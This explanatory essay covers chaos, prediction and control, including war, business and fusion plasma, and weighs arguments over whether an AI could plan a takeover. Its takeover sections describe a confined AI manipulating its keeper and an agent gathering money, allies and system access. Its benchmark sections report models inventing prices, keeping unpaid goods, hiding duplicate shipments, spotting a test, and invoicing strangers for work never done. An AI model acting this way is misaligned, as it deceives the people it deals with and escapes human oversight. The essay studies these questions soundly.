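In the Battle of Britain, luck in the daily fighting typically changed the lowest number of pilots Britain had by about 55 in either direction. If Germany had started three weeks earlier, it would have faced 165 fewer British pilots, a difference three times as large. On this evidence, even a historian who thinks Britain was almost certain to win should expect that it would have lost if Germany had started then.

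But the calculation assumes that the fighting would have continued in the same way whatever the Germans did. The British could have responded, for instance by withdrawing their fighters north of the Thames to save them for the invasion. The Germans could hardly have started early, because the Luftwaffe was still fighting in France, where it lost 1,428 aircraft. And since the method only reshuffles days that happened, it can't include a disaster or a stroke of luck unlike any in the record.

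Fagan and colleagues also think effective attacks on British airfields would have required a vastly better German intelligence organisation. The Luftwaffe sometimes bombed airfields that had nothing to do with the fighter force, and had little idea which of its tactics were working. Its uncertainty was largely epistemic, since the information it lacked existed in British files and on British runways.

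### Why war is not a card game

A professional poker player can lose thousands of hands and still make a living, because a small edge adds up over many hands. A country cannot rely on a small edge in the same way, because it may fight only one decisive war in a generation and may not survive a defeat. Even with a 95% chance of winning each such war, it has slightly less than an even chance of winning fourteen in a row.

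Military skill is also hard to recognise from small numbers of engagements. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 credited victories, the most of any pilot in the First World War. *Theory of aces* calculates whether luck could explain this. German fighter pilots recorded 6,759 victories and 810 defeats, so the average pilot won about 89% of recorded engagements. A pilot winning at that rate has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 in a row. But Germany had 2,894 fighter pilots, and if they had all been equally good, there would still have been a 29% chance that at least one would reach 80. Richthofen's score alone therefore doesn't prove that he was exceptional. He may well have been, since the same records suggest that skill differed. Pilots who survived their early fights were less likely to lose later ones.

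In war, uncertainty comes not only from chance but also from enemies who try to mislead. Before the ground attack in the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition secretly moved two army corps far to the west, beyond the end of Iraq's main defensive line. An AI that learns from enemy movements might draw confident but false conclusions from movements staged to deceive it. Unpredictable choices, like a poker player's bluffs, can also protect a weaker side from a cleverer one. However, intelligence helps both in inventing deceptions and in seeing through them.

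Commanders can also wait, retreat, attack somewhere else or stay at peace, options that card players mostly lack. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain when the conditions for it weren't met. A patient strategist could avoid every battle that luck might decide and fight only when far stronger, as the coalition was in the 1991 Gulf War. This requires estimating the odds well, which is much easier than predicting the course of a battle. But commanders can't always choose when to fight, because the enemy can attack first, and a stronger enemy has good reason to do so.

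### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), an economist and a political scientist, argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that AI will make people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheaper, the things people need to use it become more valuable. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their account of a decision in four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about which action best fits the decision maker's goals and values, and the action itself.

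Suppose an AI examines images of a truck and gives an 80% probability that it carries a missile launcher. If a commander considers killing civilians by mistake to be nine times as bad as destroying a launcher is good, a strike is justified only if the probability is above 90%. Better images may raise or lower the 80% estimate, but they cannot determine whether nine is the right weight.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) accept that machines can replace people when data is plentiful and goals are clear, as is often the case in business. They consider these conditions rare in war, where enemies hide or falsify data and allies disagree about aims. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) adds that commercial AI relies on stable institutions that war tends to disrupt.

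The argument doesn't establish a limit on how much AI can improve military results. Even when a scarce human contribution is essential, the machine's contribution can still decide who wins. The argument also applies best to AI that only makes predictions. By late 2026, AI agents could gather information and carry out long plans, which covers much of what Goldfarb and Lindsay left to people. A commander can also make some value judgements in advance, as relief agencies do when they decide how likely a flood must be before they send supplies. This is hardest for decisions that nobody foresaw, such as whether to accept an unexpected ceasefire offer.

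The United States has already used AI systems to support decisions in its war against Iran, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Their experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation, and the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) treats the displacement of human judgement as a risk even in the decision to go to war. If officers approve whatever a system recommends because they are short of time or have lost the habit of questioning it, armies could end up using less human judgement while it becomes more valuable.

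## Long-range plans: companies, states and AI takeover

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep making the most important decisions in war because machines can't choose the aims. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman give a different reason to expect people to stay in charge of companies and countries. They argue that the effects of a decision become so unpredictable over the years that a better planner has little advantage. They conclude that people with AI tools could compete with an AI that planned to take over the world.

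### The case for human leaders

Barak and Edelman classify work by how soon someone can judge it. A bridge design has a short-term goal in their sense, even if the bridge must stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before building the bridge. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

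They expect AI to surpass people at much short-term work, including programming and hacking. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI that pursues long-term goals. But that AI would face people with short-term AI of their own. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would do much better.

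Barak and Edelman reason that skill helps most at middling time horizons. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but has almost no advantage for a date three months away. They think business and politics are similar, so that limits on prediction also limit the advantage skill can give. They add that such systems may not be chaotic in the strict sense, only very sensitive to small differences.

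A chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of moves and replies. If an AI chief executive had a plan like that, the company's owners would have to follow it blindly for years to benefit. An AI adviser might instead recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a plan that a person can understand and check as the results come in. Barak and Edelman call plans like the chief executive's "three-dimensional chess" and think the real world is too unpredictable for such plans to be much use.

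### Swedish test scores

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use Dal Bó and colleagues' data on Swedish men's cognitive scores in army entrance tests. The table gives each occupation's average score in standard deviations (σ) above the average for all men. A man at +1σ scored higher than about 84% of them.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6σ | 679 |
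| Members of parliament | +0.7σ | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4σ | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6σ | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85σ | 1,926 |
| Doctors | +1.2σ | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9σ | 568 |
| Economists | +1σ | 530 |
| Political scientists | +0.9σ | 513 |

The politicians and chief executives scored lower than the professionals but earned more. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. They argue that if intelligence were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above the mean.

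No occupation in the table comes close to that standard. Doctors score +1.2σ, roughly the top 12%, and few people would conclude from that that a far more intelligent doctor would be no better at diagnosis. The chief executives' scores also rise with company size. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon, so on their account the heads of large companies should need intelligence less than the heads of small ones.

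How people get these jobs could explain the scores. Medical schools choose applicants largely for academic ability, while voters and company boards also look for many other things. Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, point out that a trade-off between intelligence and a trait such as charisma would produce the same data.

Even without a trade-off, leaders could have modest scores. Suppose that success as a chief executive depends equally on 16 independent traits, one of which is intelligence. The top 0.1% of people on the combined measure are 3.37σ above average on it. Their average on each separate trait is only

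3.37σ / √16 ≈ 0.84σ

This is almost exactly the score of the men who ran large Swedish companies. Yet in this model, each additional σ of intelligence improves performance by the same amount.

Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies already pay chief executives enough to attract more intelligent ones if that would help. But companies can hire only from the people who exist, and if intelligence and a talent for leadership were independent, about one person in a million would be in the top 0.1% for both. The data also cover only humans, so they provide little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

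One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay questioned how they classify jobs, because scientists also pursue long-term goals. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

Heninger and Johnson think the argument raises an interesting point but doesn't support its conclusion. Good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find, so the best possible performance may still require great skill. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further improvement in intelligence, but not necessarily to near zero. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson therefore think it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

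### Plots and persuasion

Heninger and Johnson think chaos rules out some kinds of takeover, including one in a story they have heard but never found in writing. In the story, a confined AI says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending in microscopic factories that could kill everyone.

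Such a plot is hopeless because the errors multiply. If a planner can predict each human reaction with probability p, and n reactions in a row must all go as predicted, the plan works with probability

pⁿ

If each reaction in a chain has a 90% chance of going as planned, a chain of 20 succeeds 12% of the time and a chain of 50 succeeds 0.5% of the time. In a real plot, later reactions would also be less likely to go as planned, because each one depends on details of the earlier ones.

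An AI might try to improve its odds by simulating the keeper's brain and testing different sentences on the copy. Heninger and Johnson argue that this would fail because neurons can behave chaotically, with a Lyapunov time typically less than a second. They expect even the most accurate copy physics allows to diverge from the real brain within about a second.

That may be slightly too strict. If the Lyapunov time is half a second and the copy's starting error is a billionth of what the AI can tolerate, the prediction horizon is about ten seconds. But most conversations last much longer. It is less clear how much chaos in neurons affects what a person does. The electrical activity of the whole brain is hard to predict, but researchers struggle to tell whether this is due to chaos or noise, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures.

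Heninger and Johnson conclude that people are probably harder to manipulate than some writers on AI assume. They had not yet checked this, but suggest doing so by looking at the most effective brainwashing by humans. They also accept that much human behaviour is predictable, partly because the statistics of a chaotic system can be stable.

Many kinds of manipulation require only statistics about how people behave. Suppose that one employee in a hundred will open a malicious attachment. If an attacker writes to 500 employees and they don't warn each other, the chance that at least one will open it is better than 99%, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one. Chaos may protect a particular person from a manipulator who needs an exact response, but it does much less to protect an organisation that an attacker can enter through any employee.

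Barak and Edelman doubt the power of superhuman persuasion for a different reason. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows that superior intelligence soon stops helping. But an adult who fails to persuade the child can still get the toy by offering another one, waiting until bedtime or taking it away.

### Plans that survive surprises

People have carried out plans that took decades in a world they could not predict, so chaos does not stop everyone from planning far ahead. As in the pinball discussion, the objection is that arguments from chaos prove too much. It doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, who claim only that *better* planners gain little.

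Their account of human progress is a bigger problem for their argument. They credit the scientific revolution with raising economic output roughly 10,000-fold, though people's brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers. They take this as evidence that shared knowledge matters more than individual brilliance. But AIs can share knowledge too, and a large population of them could pass on everything that any one of them learned. The history is therefore a reason to doubt how much a lone genius could achieve, but it doesn't show that a large group of AIs would be limited in the same way.

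Other critics reply that an AI would only have to outperform people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction. Neither side in a struggle over a company or a country could predict events ten years ahead, so a modest advantage might be enough. Barak and Edelman already compare the AI with people who have AI tools, so the remaining question is whether those tools would let people match the AI.

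Teams of people and AI may not keep outperforming AI alone. Barak and Edelman note that in chess, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the arrival of AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing itself, presumably because the people would no longer contribute anything. The American hurricane forecasters who consulted DeepMind's model also did worse than the model alone. Neither chess nor hurricane forecasting requires winning over allies or waiting years to judge results, so people might still contribute more to running a company.

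The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects more simply that a good planner chooses plans that do not rely on unpredictable facts. Money, computers, allies and access to important systems are useful in almost any future, so an agent that wants power can collect them without knowing what it will face. It can also make its surroundings more predictable. Heninger and Johnson expect any intelligent planner to prefer less chaos, and cite the political scientist James C. Scott's observation that planned forests and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones.

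This is a good answer to the idea that a better planner must see further ahead. Barak and Edelman could respond that robust plans are usually simple, and that people can also think of simple plans, such as acquiring money and allies. The AI's advantage would then come from carrying out the plan faster and with fewer mistakes.

But that response removes much of the reassurance. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might involve setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. An AI could divide these projects into tasks whose results it can check within days or months, the kind of task at which they expect AI to excel. A takeover might therefore not require much better foresight than humans have. Barak and Edelman hope that people will use AI tools for defence, for example by proving mathematically that important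 computer systems are secure. Whether this would work depends much more on the quality of the defenders' tools than on chaos.

A planner can also change course as events unfold. Barak and Edelman's imaginary chief executive gains nothing unless the company follows a single strategy to the end, but even a chess program works out its next move afresh after each reply. If the planner can attempt each step r times, the probability of completing the chain becomes

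[1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ⁿ

For the chain of 20 reactions, one spare attempt at each step raises the chance of success from 12% to 82%, and two raise it to 98%.

This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does not hurt later ones. If an AI tried to bribe an official and failed, people might shut it down before it could try again. Repeated correction also helps the defenders. A bank that checks its accounts every night can reverse a fraudulent payment without understanding the scheme behind it.

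Nobody knows how many predictable patterns in business and politics people have not yet exploited. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one strategy that people can't match, while the title implies that none exists. This criticism of the title is fair, but the possibility of such a strategy doesn't make it likely. Experiments in which AI models run businesses now provide some evidence.

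### A vending machine for a year

Barak and Edelman expected long-range planners to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries out actions and receives a reward for success. If a task takes 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, and the reward comes only after the last step, about one attempt in 23,000 reaches it. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. By 2026, AI models could work through thousands of steps without losing track of the task.

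In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email and keeps the machine stocked. Sales depend on prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. According to a slide from a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a run lasts about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide.

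The table combines the main leaderboard with later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

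Newer models have generally earned more. GPT-6 Sol finished with about 50% more money than GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-breaking models and found that the record rose by $822 a month, with an R² of 0.95. The close fit is less impressive because a record can only go up. Opus 5.5 finished with $1,947 less than the older Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the margin of error for Opus 5 alone.

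General ability doesn't guarantee a good result. Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index that combines nine sets of tests, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. Yet it came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it is a test and comes 12th"). The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

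Even the best models earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the record. Andon Labs calculated this figure without having people run the machine, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, poor bargaining and other avoidable mistakes cost the models much more than unpredictable events did.

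Competition reduced the rewards when Andon Labs put three models in charge of rival machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but its average balance fell to $10,530 and its lead over Opus 5.5 shrank from 56% to 30%. Four games are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a model running a machine alone doesn't have to plan for rivals who can respond by cutting their prices.

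The simulation only partly tests Barak and Edelman's claim. Although it covers a year, the model finds out within days whether a price or a supplier was a good choice, so most of its decisions are short-term. The customers follow fixed formulas, which a model can learn by trial and error. Dishonesty also has milder consequences than in a real business, where a supplier might sue. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up past prices when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments.

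### Real customers

AI models have done much worse with real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It made several legitimate improvements to the software but spent most of the day searching for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue. This fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI will be a better engineer than chief executive.

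In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. The models earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and another model put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours.

Three newer models each started five businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. All 15 businesses lost money.

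| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000. Astra, which turned paying customers away, came first because it spent little on advertising. Fable, which had come 12th in the simulation, made nearly all the sales. About 4% of advertisement clicks lead to purchases for a typical business run by people, compared with 1.7% for Fable.

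Three days are too short to judge a business, and many human founders would also have spent more on advertising than they earned by then. No human teams competed under the same rules. A direct test of Barak and Edelman's claim would require human and AI executives to run similar companies for years with the same AI tools. For a quicker experiment, Barak and Edelman suggest training models of different sizes on tasks with varying amounts of randomness. If they are right, the larger models' advantage should shrink as randomness increases.

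## Controlling chaotic systems: laboratory devices, spacecraft and fusion plasma

The AI models that ran real businesses sometimes had to wait hours or days to learn whether an advertisement had worked. In many machines, the result of an action can be measured within a fraction of a second, so a controller can correct thousands of small errors before any of them becomes serious. With such fast feedback, researchers have held chaotic systems steady for days, even though nobody could have predicted for long how the same systems would behave if left alone.

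### Small pushes at the right moment

Three researchers at the University of Maryland worked out a general method for doing this. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, start from the fact that chaotic motion typically contains an infinite number of unstable periodic orbits. An orbit of this kind is a pattern that the system would repeat forever if it followed the pattern exactly. In practice the slightest error carries the system away, much as a pencil balanced on its point soon falls over. The method keeps the system on one of these orbits:

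1. Record the system for a while and look for moments when it nearly repeats itself. These reveal the unstable orbits. Choose the most useful one.
2. Work out from the record how fast errors grow near that orbit, and how the orbit moves when one adjustable setting changes.
3. Wait. Chaotic motion eventually comes close to every part of its range, so the system will approach the chosen orbit without help.
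4. When it does, change the setting slightly, so that the next step takes the system back towards the orbit. Then measure again and repeat.

The controller doesn't need the equations that govern the system. A record of one measured quantity can be enough, because its recent values together indicate what the whole system is doing.

Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can even be an advantage. A small push to a stable machine changes its behaviour only slightly, so its owner is largely limited to its existing performance. A chaotic machine has many possible orbits, and its owner can switch between them by changing the pattern of small pushes. Ott and Spano (1995), in a later article also called *Controlling Chaos*, say that this sensitivity to small changes is why long-range prediction fails and why tiny perturbations are enough for control.

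### A worked example

The logistic map is a simple rule that biologists have used to describe animal populations. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is

x' = rx(1 − x)

where r describes how fast the animals breed. With r = 3.9, the population jumps chaotically between about 0.10 and 0.98. It would stay the same every year if it were exactly 1 − 1/r, or 0.744. But a small deviation from this value, d, grows 1.9-fold each year and changes sign.

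Suppose a gamekeeper can adjust r slightly each year, by an amount Δr. Near 0.744, next year's deviation is then roughly

d' ≈ −1.9d + 0.19Δr

Setting d' to zero gives Δr ≈ 10d. If the population is 0.01 too high, the gamekeeper raises r by about 0.1, to 4.0, for one year. The table shows what happens with and without these corrections.

| Year | Deviation without control | Deviation with control |
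|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.019 | −0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.035 | −0.000007 |
| 3 | −0.072 | less than a billionth |
| 4 | 0.117 | less than a billionth |
| 5 | −0.275 | less than a billionth |

The first correction isn't perfect because the formula for d' is only an approximation, but the approximation improves as the deviation shrinks. The corrections shrink too, and after two years the gamekeeper hardly has to change r.

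If the gamekeeper's count is wrong by 0.001, as real measurements can be, the correction is wrong by about 0.01 and leaves a deviation of 1.9 × 0.001, or about 0.002. The gamekeeper can correct this deviation after the next count, so it doesn't accumulate, and can keep the population within about 0.002 of the target for as long as the counts continue. A forecast from one such count would be useless after about ten years, because its error would grow by a factor of 1.9¹⁰, which is more than 600.

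The method has a price in waiting time. If r can change by at most 0.1, the gamekeeper can act only when the population is within 0.01 of the target. If its visits were spread evenly over its range, this would happen about once in 44 years. Allowing changes only a tenth as large would make the average wait ten times longer. In systems with more variables, the wait can grow faster than that. For systems with one growing and one shrinking direction of error, Ott and colleagues show that the average wait is proportional to p^(−γ), where p is the largest permitted push and

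γ = 1 + ln|λᵤ| / (2 ln(1/|λₛ|))

Here λᵤ is the factor by which errors grow in one direction at each step, and λₛ is the factor by which they shrink in the other. The researchers tested the formula on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. With their settings, errors grow 1.92-fold in one direction and shrink to 0.16 of their size in the other, so γ is about 1.18. Making the pushes a tenth as large therefore makes the wait about 15 times as long. The simulated waits agreed well with this prediction, though they scattered around it.

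Random disturbances can also knock a system out of the region where small pushes work. When Ott and colleagues added noise to the Hénon map, the system stayed near the target most of the time, but occasionally broke away and wandered chaotically until it returned by chance. It broke away less often at the lower of two noise levels. In the population example, the gamekeeper could start losing control if the counts were wrong by more than about 0.003.

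The gamekeeper can also only aim for targets that already exist in the system. Keeping the population at 0.5 would require reducing r to 2, about half its normal value, which would be a redesign of the system rather than a small push.

### How much information control requires

The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum amount of information that a controller needs. If a system multiplies small errors by a factor of λ at each step, the controller must receive more than

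log₂|λ|

bits per step to hold it at a fixed point. If errors grow in several directions, the amounts add up. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, credit Tatikonda and Mitter with a version for systems with bounded disturbances, and Nair and Evans with one in which disturbances can be arbitrarily large.

For the population example, the minimum is log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits per step, so one bit is just enough. Suppose the gamekeeper knows only that the population is in a narrow band around the target. An assistant reports whether it is in the upper or lower half of the band, which takes one bit and halves the uncertainty. The system then multiplies the remaining uncertainty by 1.9, which leaves it at 95% of its earlier size. After about 45 steps, it is ten times smaller. If the system multiplied the uncertainty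 by more than 2 at each step, one bit per step would be too little, and the uncertainty would grow however the gamekeeper used that bit.

Nair, Evans and colleagues prove the result for nonlinear systems such as this one in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. Their proof puts no limit on the controller's memory or computing power, so the minimum data rate applies to a superintelligence too. They also show that a controller can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, at least when there is no noise.

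The theorem explains why control can succeed where prediction fails. To forecast the population 100 steps ahead near the fixed point, an observer would need a starting error about 10²⁸ times smaller than the tolerable error. That requires 93 extra bits of precision in a single measurement, far more than any instrument can provide. A controller needs at least as many bits in total over those 100 steps, but it can collect them one rough measurement at a time.

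The measurements also have to arrive reliably. Minero and colleagues extended the theorem to links whose capacity varies at random. In a system that stretches errors 1.9-fold, a lost message multiplies the squared error by 1.9² = 3.61. If the system suffers random disturbances and loses more than 1/3.61 of its messages (about 28%) at random, the average squared error grows without limit, however detailed the other messages are.

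*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) finds that the data rate needed to stabilize a system depends on how uncertain the controller's model is, as well as on how unstable the system is. A more intelligent controller with a better model might therefore need fewer measurements, but it can't get below the minimum for a perfect model. The theorem also concerns a system already near its target. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding a state and reaching it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

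Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a more general limit. They measure the disorder of a system by its entropy, the number of bits an observer would need to pin down its state. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

The left-hand side is the entropy that a controller can remove if it measures the system first. ΔH_open is the most it could remove without measuring, and I is the number of bits it learns about the system's state. Each bit learned therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy, much as a bit of information in Kelly's theorem can add at most one doubling to the growth of a gambler's money.

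For example, suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it alone. Without looking, the controller can't make heads more likely. If it looks, it learns one bit and can make sure the coin shows heads. But if it could replace the coin with a two-headed one, it wouldn't need to look. This stronger action increases ΔH_open in the formula. It is one way force can substitute for information, as Branwen claims it can.

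Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem to the method of Ott and colleagues on the logistic map. Near the fixed point, every available setting of r enlarges errors, so a controller that acts without measuring the population makes them worse. To keep the population within a band 0.01 wide, the gamekeeper has to measure it to within about 0.005 at each step.

### A ribbon, a laser and a ring of fluid

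Within a year, William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano tried the method on a real object, a metal ribbon 10 cm long, 3 mm wide and 0.025 mm thick, clamped upright at its lower end (Boccaletti et al., 2000). Small changes in a magnetic field considerably change the ribbon's stiffness. The team applied a field that rose and fell 0.85 times a second, which made the ribbon bend back and forth chaotically.

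A light sensor measured the ribbon's position once per cycle. From 2,350 readings, the team found a position to which the ribbon would return every cycle if nothing disturbed it, and estimated how quickly deviations from that position grew. They then made small changes to the constant part of the magnetic field. With changes of at most 9%, the ribbon repeated the same motion for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours. The team also held it in a pattern that repeated every two cycles. The computer needed only about a thousandth of a cycle to calculate each correction.

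Similar techniques have worked on several systems that are harder to control than a ribbon that moves in a few simple ways. Boccaletti et al. report that chemists controlled a chaotic reaction by adjusting the flow of ingredients, and that a medical team regulated chaotic beating in a piece of rabbit heart by altering the time between beats. Another experiment used an upright ring of fluid heated from below. The fluid, whose motion closely follows Lorenz's three equations, kept reversing direction at irregular intervals. A controller stopped the chaotic oscillations by measuring a temperature difference between the two sides of the ring and adjusting the heater in proportion.

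Lasers were harder to control because their output fluctuates so quickly that a computer would have needed at least the length of a whole fluctuation to calculate the ideal correction. Rajarshi Roy and colleagues used a cruder rule that could be calculated in time. Their system compared the laser's brightness with a reference level at regular intervals and briefly adjusted its power supply in proportion to the difference. Adjustments of a few percent held the laser in regular patterns as long as the chaos was weak. When the chaos was strong, the team could still steady the output, but lost control if they then changed the laser's power. Later methods that updated the rule along the way kept the laser stable at up to three times its threshold power.

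### Sending a spacecraft to a comet

A small push can also move a chaotic system a long way, because its effect grows just as an error does. The formula for the prediction horizon therefore gives the time a push takes to produce a given change, with the size of the push in place of the measurement error. The push has to be larger than the error in the starting measurement, because both grow at the same rate and the error would otherwise obscure the effect of the push.

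NASA used this kind of sensitivity to send a probe to a comet. It had launched the International Sun–Earth Explorer 3 (ISEE-3) in 1978 to study the solar wind from a region between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million km from the Earth. Orbits there are unstable, so a spacecraft drifts away unless its operators occasionally correct its course. The operators later used small thruster firings to send the probe back towards the Earth and past the Moon several times. The probe had little fuel, but the Moon's gravity turned small differences in its approach into large changes of course. In September 1985, ISEE-3 flew through the tail of Comet Giacobini–Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet.

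Unlike the ribbon's controller, the people who planned this flight had to predict the motion months ahead. They could because a spacecraft's path becomes unpredictable slowly, radio tracking locates it precisely, and later firings can correct the remaining errors. Suppose that small changes in an orbit grow tenfold every two months. A push that shifts the spacecraft by 1 km will have shifted it by 1,000 km after six months. A tracking error of 100 metres will put it 100 km off course in the same time, but a small correction after three months can prevent most of that error.

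In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) were the first to confirm in a laboratory experiment that small perturbations can take a chaotic system quickly from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one. This avoids the long wait in the method of Ott and colleagues, but the system must still be able to reach the chosen state. Intelligence is more useful here than in holding a ribbon steady, because somebody has to search many possible routes for one that needs only small pushes.

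### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hydrogen at temperatures high enough for nuclear fusion. The hot gas, called plasma, holds its heat better if the magnets stretch it vertically. But a stretched plasma is unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows exponentially until the plasma hits the wall, unless the magnets push it back.

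In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network to operate all 19 control coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They trained it in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in the desired position and shape. They varied the simulated conditions because nobody knows the exact state of a real plasma, and they ended any run that entered conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. The network then controlled the real machine without further training.

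In the most unstable case reported, deviations grew at a rate of more than 1,400 per second, or 2.7-fold about every 0.7 milliseconds. The controller acted 10,000 times a second, so deviations grew by only about 15% between corrections. By the data-rate theorem, stabilizing one such instability requires at least 2,000 bits per second, less than a dial-up modem carried in the 1990s. A person who took a fifth of a second to react would be far too late, however much they knew about plasma.

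In a basic test lasting just under a second, the plasma's boundary was typically within 0.75 cm of its target, in a vessel 52 cm wide. The network also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have done this too, but only after a great deal of design work. The network's main advantage was therefore that it required less of this work. The network that ran on the machine had only four layers so that it could respond in time. A much larger network helped train it but did not run during the experiment.

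The controller regulated the plasma's overall position, shape and current. The plasma is also turbulent, but the controller did not predict or control individual eddies. The instability that the magnets correct is a simple exponential drift, so the tokamak is a good example of controlling an unstable system but a weaker example of controlling chaos than the ribbon.

By October 2026, researchers had demonstrated learned magnetic control on at least five tokamaks in Switzerland, the United States and China, according to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026). Tokamak control systems usually calculate the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements before correcting it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that was used on an American tokamak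 and works directly from the raw measurements.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller on a Chinese tokamak with the machine's usual, much simpler PID controller, which calculates each correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. In seven representative experiments, the learned controller typically kept the plasma within 1–5 mm of its target height. This was about as accurate as the PID controller, but required less effort from the coils. More sophisticated control has so far added little accuracy at this task, and PID and similar methods remain the standard on most tokamaks.

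The simple controllers are still not close to perfect. Under PID control, 95 of 251 experiments on the same machine ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Uncontrolled vertical movement accounted for 77% of the identified causes. At JET, a large European tokamak, the disruption rate fell from about 15% to below 4% as researchers found better ways to run the machine. Some of the improvement in fusion control has therefore come from avoiding dangerous states rather than recovering from them faster.

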